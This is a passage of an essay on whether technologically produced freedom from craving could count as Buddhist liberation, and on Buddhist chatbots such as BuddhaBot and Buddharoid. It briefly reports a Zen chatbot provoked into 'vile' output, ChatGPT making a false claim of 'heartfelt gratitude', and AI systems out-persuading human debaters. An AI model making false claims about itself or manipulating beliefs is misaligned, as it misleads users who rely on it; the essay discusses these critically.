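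Young hopes to combine the ultrasound with an interactive app run by AI, with human teachers as a "safety net", and imagines people buying it on Amazon. He admits that the technology is frightening but argues that people with good intentions should develop it in the open before someone who wants power does. Sanguinetti says they still need to find out whether they can measure a rise in people's usual level of equanimity, whether it is safe to cause one, whether it helps people learn mindfulness faster, and whether it makes them behave better. The 2026 trial begins to address how fast people learn. To find out whether they behave better, researchers would have to observe how participants treat other people long after the effects of the ultrasound have worn off.

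## Could freedom from craving produced from outside count as liberation?

Shinzen Young says his ultrasound device won't replace enlightenment, but other writers have asked whether some later technology might. Nobody has shown that a drug or device permanently removes even one craving, so these writers are arguing about how to judge such a change if it ever happens. Some consider only what the person is like afterwards, while others also consider how the person changed.

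### Pills, training wheels and a wooden stick

In *Buddhism and Neuroethics* (2009), the philosopher Andrew Fenton argued that Buddhists could take methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, to help them stay mindful during the day. Hughes writes in *Using Neurotechnologies to Develop Virtues* (2012) that Fenton thought Mahāyāna Buddhists would be especially open to this, because they could regard the drug as skillful means. According to a blog summary, *A Buddhist perspective* (2010), he also thought Buddhists might object to a drug that caused "social or personal harm", or that people took out of self-interest.

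Fenton's drug helps people practise but doesn't replace the practice. The father in the Lotus Sutra used a false promise to get his children out of the house, whereas a pill might get a restless student to sit still without anyone having to lie. It is less certain that the student would learn more. *Stimulating meditation* describes an experiment that combined one dose of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, with brief mindfulness training. The researchers found that a drug could make people more mindful for a while, but found no evidence that it added to the effect of the training. A single dose is a weak test of a drug that someone might take during years of practice.

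James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, goes much further than Fenton. He argues that self-control, patience and concentration depend partly on genes and brain chemistry, so technology could strengthen them. In *Buddhism and Cognitive Enhancement* (2012), he discusses appetite drugs and stomach surgery as aids to self-discipline. He says people will at first use neurotechnologies as "temporary spiritual training wheels", but thinks these may later become "the principal means of self-transformation". Once people can permanently alter the genes that affect their brains, or install devices that direct their thoughts, he says the distinction between traditional practice and technology "may become moot".

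Hughes doesn't think anything like this exists yet. When Richard Eskow asked him about a pill or an electrical charge that would enlighten people, he said that magnetic stimulation of the brain can already produce a feeling of oneness with one's surroundings. "It's not enlightenment", he added, because it doesn't improve people's moral behaviour or make it easier for them to relate to their children. His objection is to the device's results, so it wouldn't apply to a better device that did change how people behaved.

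The Zen teacher Brad Warner replied to Hughes in Tricycle. He doesn't believe drugs could create real compassion, but his main objection would stand even if they could. He writes that a crucial part of Buddhist practice is "learning to wake up by oneself". In a story he tells, a student praised the stick that many Zen temples use to rouse sleepy meditators by hitting them on the shoulders. Warner's teacher, Gudo Nishijima, said that the student might be right, but that he thought it was better to learn to wake up by yourself.

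The story also shows that Zen teachers disagree about this. Those who use the stick evidently don't think a blow from someone else spoils the practice, presumably because the student still has to do the meditating. Warner's view that Buddhist practice is never about reaching goals also fits Zen better than the Pali canon, which compares the path to liberation to a road people take to reach Rājagaha.

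Warner thinks the Buddhist precept against intoxicants is also about waking up on one's own. But the Pali terms Sarbacker (2025) discusses in connection with it are *majja*, an intoxicant, and *pamāda*, heedlessness, and neither concerns self-reliance. Sarbacker reports that many traditionalists extend the precept to all psychoactive substances, but he argues that psychedelics are defensible in Buddhist ethics if they count as medicine. The precept is a good reason to avoid drugs that make people careless, but a weaker reason to avoid drugs that make them attentive.

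### Choosing what to want

*The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* (Ryan and Savulescu, 2025) makes the strongest claim about craving, though it is not about Buddhism. Ryan and Savulescu compare semaglutide with Antabuse, which makes alcoholics feel sick if they drink, and with stomach surgery, which makes people feel full or ill if they overeat. With Antabuse or surgery, the desire often remains and can take over a person's attention, but semaglutide, they write, "frees a person from the problematic desire". They add that, in a way, it lets people choose their own desires, which makes them more autonomous on the view that autonomy means having the desires one wants to have.

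Antabuse and semaglutide act on different levels of defilement in Buddhaghosa's three-level scheme. Antabuse acts on what a person does, while semaglutide acts on the wanting that obsesses the mind. Ryan and Savulescu give no evidence that semaglutide also removes the third level, the underlying tendency.

Autonomy, as they define it, also differs from liberation. A man who wants to lose his appetite so that other people will admire him becomes more autonomous in their sense when the drug works. A Buddhist would say that he still craves admiration. His desire about which desires to have may itself be a craving, and the drug does not remove it.

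In *The risks of erasing our desire with Ozempic*, the philosopher Tooming objects that a desire is part of how a person sees and cares about the world, so people lose something when they treat it as an alien force and erase it. He would rather people shape their desires with their imagination. Buddhists would agree that a person should get to know a craving before getting rid of it, but they have less reason to regret losing it, since they think the outlook it expresses is mistaken.

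### Is there an authentic self to betray?

Hughes rejects the worry that someone who becomes kind by taking a drug isn't authentically kind. Buddhists don't believe in an authentic self, he argues, so "the medicated person is no more or less authentic" than anyone else. In his view, all that matters is whether the drug helps people deal with their lives and make spiritual progress.

This is a good answer if "authentic" means true to a fixed inner self. But the word can also mean genuine. A forged Rembrandt is inauthentic in that sense, though it has no inner self to be untrue to. Someone who asks whether a drug can produce authentic insight may only want to know whether the result would really be insight, and the doctrine of non-self doesn't answer that question. Hughes partly accepts this, because he adds that the worry about authenticity is also about whether technology and spiritual exercises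 have similar results.

A reader who commented on the essay at the IEET, the institute that Hughes directed, wrote that non-self means nothing in a person is static, but this doesn't make every way of changing a person equally good. Harvey's account of a person as a series of mental and physical events supports this reader, because we can use it to distinguish between ways of changing a person without assuming a permanent self. If a woman trains her attention for ten years, the training happens in her series of events, but if a surgeon alters her brain, the work happens in the surgeon's series and only the result is in hers.

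Hughes can therefore use non-self to answer people who think that technology would make them untrue to who they really are. But non-self doesn't show that an implant is as good as practice. To show that, he would also have to answer the objections that the person would depend on the supplier, wouldn't know what a liberated person knows, and wouldn't have done the work.

### When the prescription runs out

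Warner asks what happens when the device breaks down or the insurer stops paying. Borrmann (2023) raises the same problem in *Reflections on Perspectives of Transhumanism, Buddhist Transhumanism, and Buddhist Modernism*. She finds it hard to speak of liberation when a person is "fully dependent on the functionality of a device", and points out that Buddhists aim for a state that doesn't depend on any cause or condition.

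Hughes compares someone who is compassionate only while taking a drug to a diabetic who depends on insulin. He says the drug would still have made that person more compassionate. That is true, but insulin manages diabetes without curing it. A drug that people must keep taking would likewise only manage their craving, whereas liberation is supposed to be a cure.

The objection is much weaker against a single operation that leaves no device behind. The patient would depend on her brain staying as the surgeon left it, but a monk depends on his brain too. Calling nibbāna unconditioned doesn't strengthen the objection, because Buddhists teach an eightfold path to it and so accept that a person's *reaching* it has conditions. Similarly, Rājagaha doesn't depend on the road that leads there, and a traveller who has arrived no longer needs the road. The objection rules out treatments that people keep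 needing to stay free of craving, but not ones they need only once.

### Missing knowledge and missing effort

Brady (2023), in *Ethics of Enhancement*, accepts technology as an aid to Buddhist practice. He thinks it might help people whose brains make it unusually hard to develop compassion, such as some people with antisocial personality disorder. But he says that a longer life or a stronger memory does little about ignorance and craving, the root causes of suffering, and that for Buddhists only the Eightfold Path can solve these. This is easy to accept for his examples, because nobody would expect a better memory to end craving, but they don't show whether a device that acts on craving itself could do so.

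Ignorance is a harder problem for Hughes. Liberation is the end of delusion as well as of craving and hatred, so someone who no longer craves anything but still takes impermanent things to be permanent is not liberated, however the craving ended. Unlike most objections to shortcuts, this one concerns the result, so it would apply equally to a monk who had meditated for forty years without gaining any understanding.

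Hughes replies, in effect, that technology could improve wisdom too. He says wisdom requires general intelligence, "and the more the better", and a concentrated and spacious mind. A drug that made people cleverer might help them follow an argument for impermanence, but it wouldn't by itself give them insight.

Warner's objection about effort is a separate one. Ryan and Savulescu answer a similar complaint, that semaglutide is the "easy way out", by pointing out that patients still have to diet, exercise and put up with side effects. Their reply is fair to the patients, but Warner could accept all of it, because the effort that matters to Buddhists is the effort to understand and abandon craving.

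Effort could matter as a means to understanding, in which case someone who reached the same understanding by another route would lack nothing. Buddhists also disagree about how much effort a person needs. Hughes reminds Eskow that some expect the path to take many lifetimes, while Dzogchen teachers offer a rapid one.

Effort could also matter for its own sake. This seems to be what Warner means when he says that acquiring a quality is not the same as learning to develop it. He is right that no surgeon can give a woman a past in which she practised. But she may not need that past to be liberated, just as a man can reach a summit by helicopter without climbing the mountain.

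Someone liberated by surgery would still have to be capable of right effort afterwards, because it is one of the ten qualities that the Buddha listed for the carpenter. A patient who lay smiling in bed and made no effort at anything would not meet this requirement.

### The hen and the incubator

Two discourses suggest a better defence of outside help than any that Hughes gives. In *Saṃyutta Nikāya* 22.101, the Buddha says that a monk who doesn't develop his mind won't be liberated, however much he wishes for it. He compares the monk to a hen. Whether her chicks can hatch depends on whether she sits on her eggs properly, not on whether she wants them to hatch. In discourse 2 of the "Book of the Tens" in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, he says that virtuous people don't need to will themselves to be free of regret, because this follows naturally from virtue. Joy, calm and concentration follow in turn.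 A concentrated person sees things as they are, and dispassion and liberation follow from that.

Both discourses describe liberation as arising when its conditions are present. One could argue that it then doesn't matter who supplies the conditions, just as an incubator hatches eggs as well as a hen does. Applying the discourses to this dispute is an extrapolation, though, because neither is about one person changing another's mind.

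The incubator works, however, because it supplies the same warmth as the hen, and cracking the shells after a week would not work. By the same reasoning, a technology would have to produce the conditions that the Buddha names, including mindfulness and the factors of the eightfold path, in the person who is to be liberated. In the second discourse, dispassion comes after seeing things as they are, so a device that made people dispassionate without that seeing would be like cracking the shell. A device that helped them concentrate might be closer to an incubator, although the Buddha's sequence begins with virtue and he doesn't say what happens to someone who starts in the middle.

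In the simile, the hen who warms the eggs stands for the monk, not for a helper, so the Buddha isn't saying that someone else can do the warming. The causal argument shows only that an outside source doesn't automatically keep freedom from craving from counting as liberation.

### Trained or programmed?

If practice and surgery are both merely causes, it may seem arbitrary to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues in a similar way that nobody has free will. He first describes a man whose brain is controlled remotely by others, who decide what he wants and does. Most people would say this man isn't free. Pereboom then imagines that the controllers programmed the man only once, long ago, and next that his community trained him strictly as a child. In the final case, the man's choices have ordinary causes that leave him no alternative. Pereboom sees no important difference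 between one case and the next, so he concludes that the last man isn't free either.

The case of strict training should make Buddhist monks uncomfortable, because monasteries train people too. Someone on Hughes's side could reverse the argument and say that if a monk can be free even though his teachers shaped him, perhaps a patient shaped by her surgeon can be free too.

Rick Repetti, a philosopher who has defended free will by drawing on Buddhist meditation, offers a way to tell such cases apart. He thinks meditators gain control over their own minds. They notice an impulse before they act on it, and they learn to change which impulses they have. The man with the implant lacks this control, even when he does exactly what he wants. *A Buddhist Theory of Free Will* (2010), a discussion of one of Repetti's papers, explains that he takes mental freedom to come in degrees. People can become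 freer without there being an exact point at which they become free, just as sand can form a heap without there being an exact number of grains that makes it one.

For Repetti, then, a change should be judged by how much control it leaves people with, and being caused to change doesn't make them unfree. By his standard, a device that helped people notice their impulses would make them freer, while one that fixed them in a pleasant mood would not. Borrmann similarly says that Buddhists would avoid getting stuck in any mental state, including bliss. A bad teacher could also fail Repetti's test by leaving students unable to question what they have learned.

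### Four people who want nothing

The following case is invented, and two of its treatments don't exist. It applies the early texts' requirements to people those texts don't discuss. Four people have equally low craving. They answer every questionnaire the same way, and none of them turns to drink, insults others or seeks compliments.

| | How the craving stopped | Does it stay away without further treatment? | Do they understand it? | Did they practise? |
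|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a weekly injection suppresses it | no | no | no |
| Omar | a surgeon permanently removed the disposition to crave | yes | no | no |
| Ines | a surgeon gave her insight, which ended it | yes | yes | no |
| Daniel | he meditated for twenty years until insight ended it | yes | yes | yes |

Ruth's case is the easiest to judge because her craving will return if she misses her injections, so the drug has only suppressed it. Hughes would call the drug an adjunct to practice, Warner would not call it practice at all, and neither has to regard her as liberated.

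Omar is a harder case than the baby because, unlike the baby, he has no underlying tendency to crave. Suppose he still believes that he has a permanent self and that his house will always be there. When the house burns down, he is astonished but not upset. He isn't liberated by the Buddhist definition, which requires the end of delusion as well as craving. We can conclude this without appealing to his lack of effort.

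A Buddhist might deny that Omar could exist, because if craving grows out of ignorance, it should return in a man who is still ignorant, whatever the surgeon removed. This prediction could be wrong. If such a man's craving never returned, he still wouldn't count as liberated, but Buddhists would have to reconsider whether ignorance is enough to bring craving back.

People who judge by the outcome and people who judge by the process disagree about whether Ines is liberated. She sees as clearly as Daniel does that whatever she used to crave is impermanent and isn't a self, and she still sees it when she is ill or when someone offers her a fortune. If only the outcome counts, she is liberated. Warner would presumably say that she isn't, because she didn't learn to wake up by herself.

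In the table, her surgeon produces only the insight, and the insight ends her craving. She therefore meets the requirement in Vasubandhu's definition that discernment do the separating. If the surgeon had removed the craving directly and given her the insight as an extra, the insight would not have ended her craving. Her case would then be like Omar's, except that she would also have learned something.

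The early texts don't clearly support Warner's view of Ines. They teach that nobody can liberate another person, which implies that someone like Ines will never exist. They don't add that she wouldn't count as liberated if she did. On the texts' own terms, her existence would be better evidence that their claim about effort is false than that her freedom is fake. Someone who wants to deny that she is liberated has to hold that the effort is valuable in itself, and the strongest Pali passages on effort don't argue for that.

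Many Shin Buddhists would object to the whole comparison, since they distrust the kind of effort Daniel is proud of. They would have no reason to welcome the surgeon either, because he is an ordinary person and not a Buddha.

### Can anyone install direct knowledge?

Ines's case depends on a surgeon being able to give someone insight, which could mean several things. He might give her the *belief* that all things are impermanent. She would then be like a student who takes it on a teacher's word, except that she wouldn't remember the teacher. Or he might give her a vivid memory of having seen it in meditation, which would be worse because the memory would be false. She wouldn't know the truth for herself in either case, however certain she felt.

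In the most promising version, the surgeon would instead change how Ines attends to things, so that she began to notice sensations and thoughts changing as they happened. Removing a cataract clears an obstacle, but the patient still does the seeing. Similarly, the surgeon would make it easier for Ines to see impermanence, but she would see it for herself, in her own experience.

In discourse 75 of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the Buddha tells of a man blind from birth who is tricked into buying a dirty rag as a clean white cloth. A doctor cures his blindness with medicine, and when the man can see, he loses his desire for the rag. The Buddha uses the story to describe what would happen if he taught his listener, Māgandiya, and Māgandiya came to see. He tells Māgandiya to keep company with good people, hear the teaching and practise it, and says that he will then know for himself. The doctor's role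 in the simile allows for a good deal of help, but the Buddha's own treatment is instruction, and the man has to look at the rag before he stops wanting it.

If this is the right way to think about Ines, she differs less from Daniel. She would still have to look at her own craving steadily enough to be free of it, which is a large part of what Buddhists mean by practice. The device would have spared her some of the years of preparation. An operation that left her nothing to look at for herself could give her only a belief. The knowledge claim therefore survives either way, because an outsider can give her the ability to see but she must do the seeing herself. This is an inference from how "direct" knowledge differs from belief, and it would fail if some operation could produce the seeing itself, complete and accurate, in a single moment. That isn't obviously impossible, because if each moment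 of insight is an event with causes, a surgeon who knew the causes might be able to bring them together.

A surgeon would first need to know what insight is. Tempone-Wiltshire (2024), in *Seeking the Neural Correlates of Awakening*, evaluates attempts to find awakening in the brain and shows that Buddhists disagree about what it is, both within and between traditions. He adds that its meaning depends on context and that it may be impossible to put into words. A surgeon who copied the brain activity of people who reported a feeling of oneness might reproduce only the feeling. Hershock (2024), in *No Attainment, Nothing to Attain*, argues that the spiritual value of meditation and psychedelics lies in how they alter consciousness, which he understands in terms of relationships, rather than in the experiences themselves. On his view, even a perfect copy of Daniel's best hour of meditation wouldn't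 have the value of Daniel's practice unless it also changed how Ines related to other people and things.

This gives some force to Warner's question of who will program the devices and decide what counts as enlightened behaviour. Brady worries that governments might force such technologies on dissidents to change their values. Both concerns are good reasons to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, but they don't show that the result could never be liberation, because an operation can be wrong to perform and still work. In practice, though, whether the operation is wrong and whether it works are connected. A surgeon who installed obedience and called it equanimity might produce patients who sincerely said they were free. Like the elder Mahānāga, they would need someone else to test them, preferably someone the surgeon had not operated on.

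## Can an AI system point the way?

Surgery cannot yet give anyone insight, but monks in Bhutan can already ask a chatbot about Buddhism. A chatbot works through words, as the Buddha did when he taught, and people can choose whether to act on them. This makes it much closer to pointing the way than a brain implant would be. But a chatbot has never felt or overcome craving, and Buddhists disagree about whether that disqualifies it as a guide.

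### From quoting scripture to explaining it

Seiji Kumagai, a professor of Buddhist studies at Kyoto University, built BuddhaBot with the programmer Toshikazu Furuya. Kumagai is also a temple abbot, according to the Japanese news agency Kyodo. In *Development of Buddhist AI, AR, and VR* (2022), he explains that a monk had asked him how to stop the decline of Buddhism in Japan, where by some estimates 30% of temples will close by 2040. He thought many Buddhists wished they could "consult the Buddha anytime, anywhere".

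For the first version, announced in March 2021, his team took about 200 questions and answers from the Sutta Nipāta, the collection that contains Dhotaka's questions. They used Sentence-BERT, a program that compares sentences by meaning, to find a passage that fitted the user's question. The answers were the words of scripture in modern translation. The team later added the rest of the Sutta Nipāta, the Dhammapada, and the Udānavarga, which is a collection of verses similar to the Dhammapada.

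For the first version, the team chose only teachings that modern people could understand, according to Kyoto University's press release *ブッダで悩みを解決、仏教対話 AI「ブッダボット」の開発* (2021). The release adds that if an answer doesn't suit today's society, Buddhists may need to revise the doctrine behind it. This makes some sense for old social rules, but less for the account of how craving ends, because finding the path inconvenient is no reason to change the goal.

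BuddhaBot-Plus, which followed in 2023, combines the older system with ChatGPT. It gives phrases from scripture, and then ChatGPT adds an interpretation. Kyoto University's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025) says the problem of uncertain sources has been solved because the system has learned the original texts. That may be true of the quotations, which a user can look up. But a general-purpose model writes the explanations, and the makers hope it will produce "unprecedented philosophical interpretations", which can't come from the old texts alone.

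Kumagai's group has also made a chatbot modelled on Vasubandhu, using his *Abhidharmakośa*, and one modelled on Shinran, using a text about faith in Amida. Someone who asked how to be free of craving could therefore be told by BuddhaBot to exert themselves, as the Dhammapada teaches, and by Shinran-Bot to distrust exertion, as Shinran did. Both answers might be accurate, and the makers influence which one a user gets by choosing each chatbot's texts.

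### Monks, visitors and a robot

The group kept BuddhaBot from the public until a Buddhist organization, Bhutan's Central Monastic Body, asked for it. Under the plan Kyoto University announced in 2025, 100 to 200 monks would try the English version while the two sides wrote guidelines. A trial in the capital, Thimphu, would follow in the 2026 financial year, and general use in Bhutan's Buddhist communities in the 2027 financial year. Choten Dorji, the secretary of a monastic council, opened the chatbot for Kyodo. Its answer to a question about how to stop feeling jealous was to follow the Dhammapada, purify the mind and practise compassion.

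In February 2026 the group presented Buddharoid, a two-legged robot about 130 centimetres tall that runs BuddhaBot-Plus. Engineers trained it to walk solemnly, make gestures of respect and put its palms together, according to Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot ‘Buddharoid’* (2026). In Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026), Kumagai asks it how people can be happy when the news is gloomy, and it answers that they should put their own state of mind in order. Iikura-Gross (2026) reports in *Kyoto University Team Made an AI Buddharoid* that it gave a reporter advice about overthinking, saying not to follow thoughts blindly and to try letting them go. The group isn't selling the robot and uses it only at events. Kumagai wants specialists such as monks to work with it before anyone decides how much of their work it should take over.

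These answers are sensible but general, and none mentions craving. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the Buddha left the four noble truths out of his advice to the Kalamas. But he also trained monks in stages, and the systems Kyoto University describes answer questions rather than follow a student's progress. A monk working alongside the robot could follow that progress.

Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, writes that the developers of Xian'er, a robot monk in Beijing, meant it as skillful means (*upāya*), to attract visitors to the temple and bring Buddhism into the modern world. Some young practitioners now talk to Xian'er and even practise with it online, treating it to some extent as a *kalyāṇamitra*, the kind of spiritual friend whose company the Buddha praised. Travagnin describes how people use Xian'er, but not which texts its answers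 draw on or how accurate those answers are.

### Checking the answers

In 2021 BuddhaBot's makers admitted that its accuracy was low and it could mislead users, so they limited it to researchers and selected testers. Buddhistdoor Global reported that early answers sometimes didn't match the question or had faulty grammar. Kyoto University gives no accuracy figures in its 2025 and 2026 releases, and there seems to be no independent test of the chatbot's advice. Dorji told Kyodo that BuddhaBot "is truthful and never lies". He may be right that it never lies, since lying requires an intention to deceive, but it can still be wrong.

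The two versions are also likely to make different mistakes. The first version could return a genuine verse unrelated to the question, which a user would probably notice. BuddhaBot-Plus can give a fluent explanation that fits the question but misreads the verse, and only someone who knows the text would notice.

The makers of NORBU, another Buddhist chatbot, say in Handful of Leaves' *How reliable is Norbu the Chatbot?* that a team of Dharma experts verifies its sources. This is worth doing, but it doesn't check the chatbot's answers. Translation has a better test, a set of 2,662 bilingual passages from 32 texts that Nehrdich, Chen and Bingenheimer (2025) assembled to measure how well AI models translate Buddhist Chinese into English. A test of spiritual advice would be harder to mark, because experts disagree about passages such as the Buddha's reply to Dhotaka, but they could still count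 invented quotations and wrong attributions.

### Directions from someone who has never been there

In the Buddha's simile, Moggallāna can direct travellers to Rājagaha because he knows the road. A map could also have guided them, as long as someone had surveyed the road.

In discourse 16 of the *Dīgha Nikāya*, shortly before his death, the Buddha tells Ānanda not to think that the monks will have no teacher, because the teaching and discipline he has given them will be their teacher. So a guide doesn't have to be someone who has walked the path. Human guides haven't always finished it either. The elder Mahānāga taught Dhammadinna, who was liberated although Mahānāga himself was not.

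This supports BuddhaBot only up to a point. The Buddha was referring to what he had taught, and Buddhists trust it because they believe he had reached the end of the path. When the first BuddhaBot returned a passage of scripture, the passage had the same authority as in a book, but the explanations in BuddhaBot-Plus don't have that authority. A user who takes them for the Buddha's teaching is like a blind man in the Caṅkī Sutta who holds on to another blind man.

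Earlier in discourse 16, the Buddha tells the monks that when someone claims to be passing on his words, they should compare those words with the discourses and the discipline before accepting or rejecting them, and discard whatever doesn't fit. A Bhutanese monk who knows the scriptures can do this with a chatbot's answer. Kumagai also hopes to help people who bring a robot the worries they can't share with anyone else, and it is much harder for them to make this comparison.

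The monk and translator Sujato objects to AI more fundamentally. The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT "has no inner being, it has been nowhere, it has endured nothing". On this view, its sentences only appear to mean something. A printed *Dhammapada* has no inner life or experience either, but a person composed its verses and meant something by them, so the objection is much stronger against the sentences a model generates than against the verses it quotes.

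*What AI Means for Buddhism* (Nervig, 2024) discusses a published conversation in which a Google engineer asked LaMDA, an earlier chatbot, about a Zen saying on enlightenment. LaMDA answered that enlightenment never goes away, but that an enlightened person can return to the ordinary state to help others and "then go back into enlightenment". Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, replies that awakening changes a person's entire perspective and that nobody switches it off and on. LaMDA's description is closer to what Buddhaghosa called suppression. But the mistake doesn't show that a guide must have made the journey to awakening, since a well-read person who had never meditated could have corrected it, as could a better chatbot.

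A guide's experience probably matters more when the guide has to judge a student's progress. Mahānāga sincerely believed he was liberated until Dhammadinna tested him, and he would have told a chatbot the same. A system that knows only what students write about themselves is unlikely to notice such a mistake, though it might ask questions that lead the student to notice it.

### Examining a language model

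The householder in the Caṅkī Sutta examines a monk for greed, hatred and delusion before trusting him. He looks for greed because it makes people unreliable, but a language model can be unreliable without being greedy. So even if ChatGPT has no desires or feelings and can't wish anything for anyone, as an essay in Tricycle argues, passing the tests for greed and hatred wouldn't show that it's reliable. A baby does no evil either, but it isn't a perfected ascetic, and nobody would take spiritual advice from it. The essay also raises a concern about ChatGPT expressing "heartfelt gratitude" to the staff of a meditation centre who had liked its poem. If ChatGPT has no feelings, that was a false claim about itself, and a householder who heard a monk make such a claim would have reason to doubt what else he said.

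Delusion is harder to rule out, because models learn from what people have written. Jiryu Rutschman-Byler, a Zen abbot, warned users of his chatbot Roshibot that it could replicate the "greed, hate, and delusion of the internet". Greed and hatred could therefore appear in a chatbot's answers even if it felt neither.

Rutschman-Byler had reason to be careful. Nervig reports that his first chatbot imitated the late Zen teacher Shunryu Suzuki, and that he found one of its answers "elegant". Then a computational linguist in his community provoked it into saying things he called "vile and egregious", and he took it offline. Like Mahānāga's fear of the elephant, the fault appeared only under provocation. Newer models may be harder to provoke, and examiners can provoke a chatbot thousands of times, far more than any monk would tolerate.

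Other parts of the traditional examination are less useful for judging an AI system. In the Vīmaṃsaka Sutta, the monk asks how long a teacher has been the way he is. BuddhaBot-Plus ran on ChatGPT-4 in 2023 and on OpenAI's o1-mini by February 2025, so someone who had watched it for two years would have seen two different models. The householder also learns from how a monk behaves, but Buddharoid puts its palms together because engineers trained it to, so he can't infer reverence from the gesture.

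A householder in Bhutan could examine the makers instead. The Tricycle author writes that companies build AI for profit, and that the rich and powerful are not known for being free of greed, hatred and delusion. Kumagai's group held back a system that it thought might mislead people, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI makes the model that writes the explanations, and the householder has little chance of observing the company closely.

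### Those who refuse and those who welcome it

In the Digital Orientalist essay, an art historian and archaeologist considers Buddhism and AI "fundamentally incompatible", partly because Buddhists practise with the body. On this view, Buddharoid only imitates meditation, because it has no mind and can't perceive its own body. This is a good reason to deny that the robot meditates, but it could still give good instructions for meditating. The author also objects to AI's environmental costs, its military uses, and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had to read horrific material to make ChatGPT less toxic. Someone could refuse the technology for these reasons even if its advice were always accurate.

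The same essay describes Buddhists who would rather change the technology. The Buddhist Digital Resource Center is publishing Tibetan texts in machine-readable form so that AI models will misrepresent Buddhism less often. Chris Scammell, a founder of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, is wary of aligning AI with human interests because those interests have often expressed greed, hatred and delusion.

melpine, in *Robo-Monks*, is more welcoming. This Buddhist blogger writes books with AI systems and thinks that non-self dissolves the distinction between natural and artificial minds. But the blogger also writes, "You cannot read your way to compassion", and believes that it passes between beings in "living exchange". If that is true, scripture has the same limitation as a chatbot.

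Travagnin asks why people would replace their silent connection to a bodhisattva with a more tangible and "seemingly controllable" one to an AI. Being controllable could be a drawback in a spiritual friend. The Buddha told Mālunkyāputta that he was wrong, but someone who can rephrase a question until they like the answer may never be told they are wrong.

### A machine with no self to overcome

Most of these writers ask whether a machine can help people become free of craving. In *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium* (2025), the sociologist Primož Krašovec suggests that the machine itself may be better suited to awakening than people are. He draws on Vasubandhu's argument that the self is only a label for a stream of events. He adds that all living intelligence involves desire, so people who try to overcome desire are using the kind of mind that produces it. He cites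 a Zen story in which a master polishes a tile and says he is making a mirror. When his student objects that this is impossible, the master asks how sitting in meditation could make the student a Buddha. For Krašovec, the tile is the human being, who can't overcome being human while remaining human. A machine isn't alive, so it could leave desire aside without struggling against it.

Krašovec also thinks that today's AI depends less on fixed concepts than earlier systems, which followed explicit rules written by programmers, and so may access reality more directly. This is doubtful for chatbots, because they learn from human language and could pick up human concepts with it. Krašovec himself warns that AI may reproduce human limitations.

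He also concedes that having no self is necessary but not sufficient for what he calls "machine Buddhism". He grants that a machine that bypassed feeling would also lack compassion, and that its freedom wouldn't release human beings from suffering. He acknowledges, too, that his Buddhist examples all come from Mahāyāna traditions.

The early texts give a further reason for doubt, because they describe liberation as the end of craving through insight, and a machine that never craved has no craving to end. Krašovec says that machines don't suffer, in which case they also have no suffering to be liberated from. He also considers awakening nearly impossible for humans, whereas the Pali canon describes many people who achieved it.

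Even if a future machine had neither craving nor delusion, it wouldn't necessarily be a good guide. It would be like someone born in Rājagaha who had never travelled the road from Sāvatthī. They could describe the city in detail but would have to ask a traveller for the route.

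## When does an AI system take over the part that must be one's own?

A guide who knows the road well can still do too much for the traveller. Based on the claims about effort, knowledge and reliance, an AI system could do this in three ways. Researchers have recently studied something similar to each: how students practise, how people form beliefs, and how far they hand their decisions over to a chatbot.

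These studies are about school mathematics, political opinions, anagrams and everyday conversations. None of them measured craving or liberation, so they apply to the Buddhist path only by analogy.

### Practising with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested what happens when students practise mathematics with a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomized trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, which would give them the answers. Others had a version that gave hints but withheld the answers, and a third group worked without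 AI. Afterwards they all took a test on their own.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Students who got hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Bastani's business school, students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they could learn.

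A practice problem is useful because working it out changes the student. The answer itself is of little use, since the teacher already has it. The same is true of meditation. The Buddha already knew that a monk's feelings are impermanent, so the monk's correct report of this matters less than how meditating changes him.

The students who received hints solved more than twice as many practice problems as the group without AI, yet learned no more. The hints prevented the harm, but they probably also accounted for much of the students' success in practice.

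Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a later review of research, also warns that students who depend too much on chatbots may remember less, and that using them without guidance can harm critical thinking. FutureEd describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which students use AI to skip the mental work they would learn from. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and FutureEd adds that no single study can settle how much harm AI is doing.

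A meditator is safer than a mathematics student in one respect, because he can't copy someone else's concentration. But suppose he asks a chatbot why he gets restless whenever he sits down to meditate, and the answer is that he craves approval. This sounds right to him, so he stops observing the restlessness. Like a student who has copied an answer, he may be too optimistic about how much he has learned.

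### Conviction without seeing

The knowledge claim separates seeing something from accepting it on another's word. AI systems are now very good at getting people to accept things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policies and been paid to research them.

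The debaters moved opinions about 8 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them about 13 or 14 points more. The AI systems' advantage came mainly from how much they wrote. They sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

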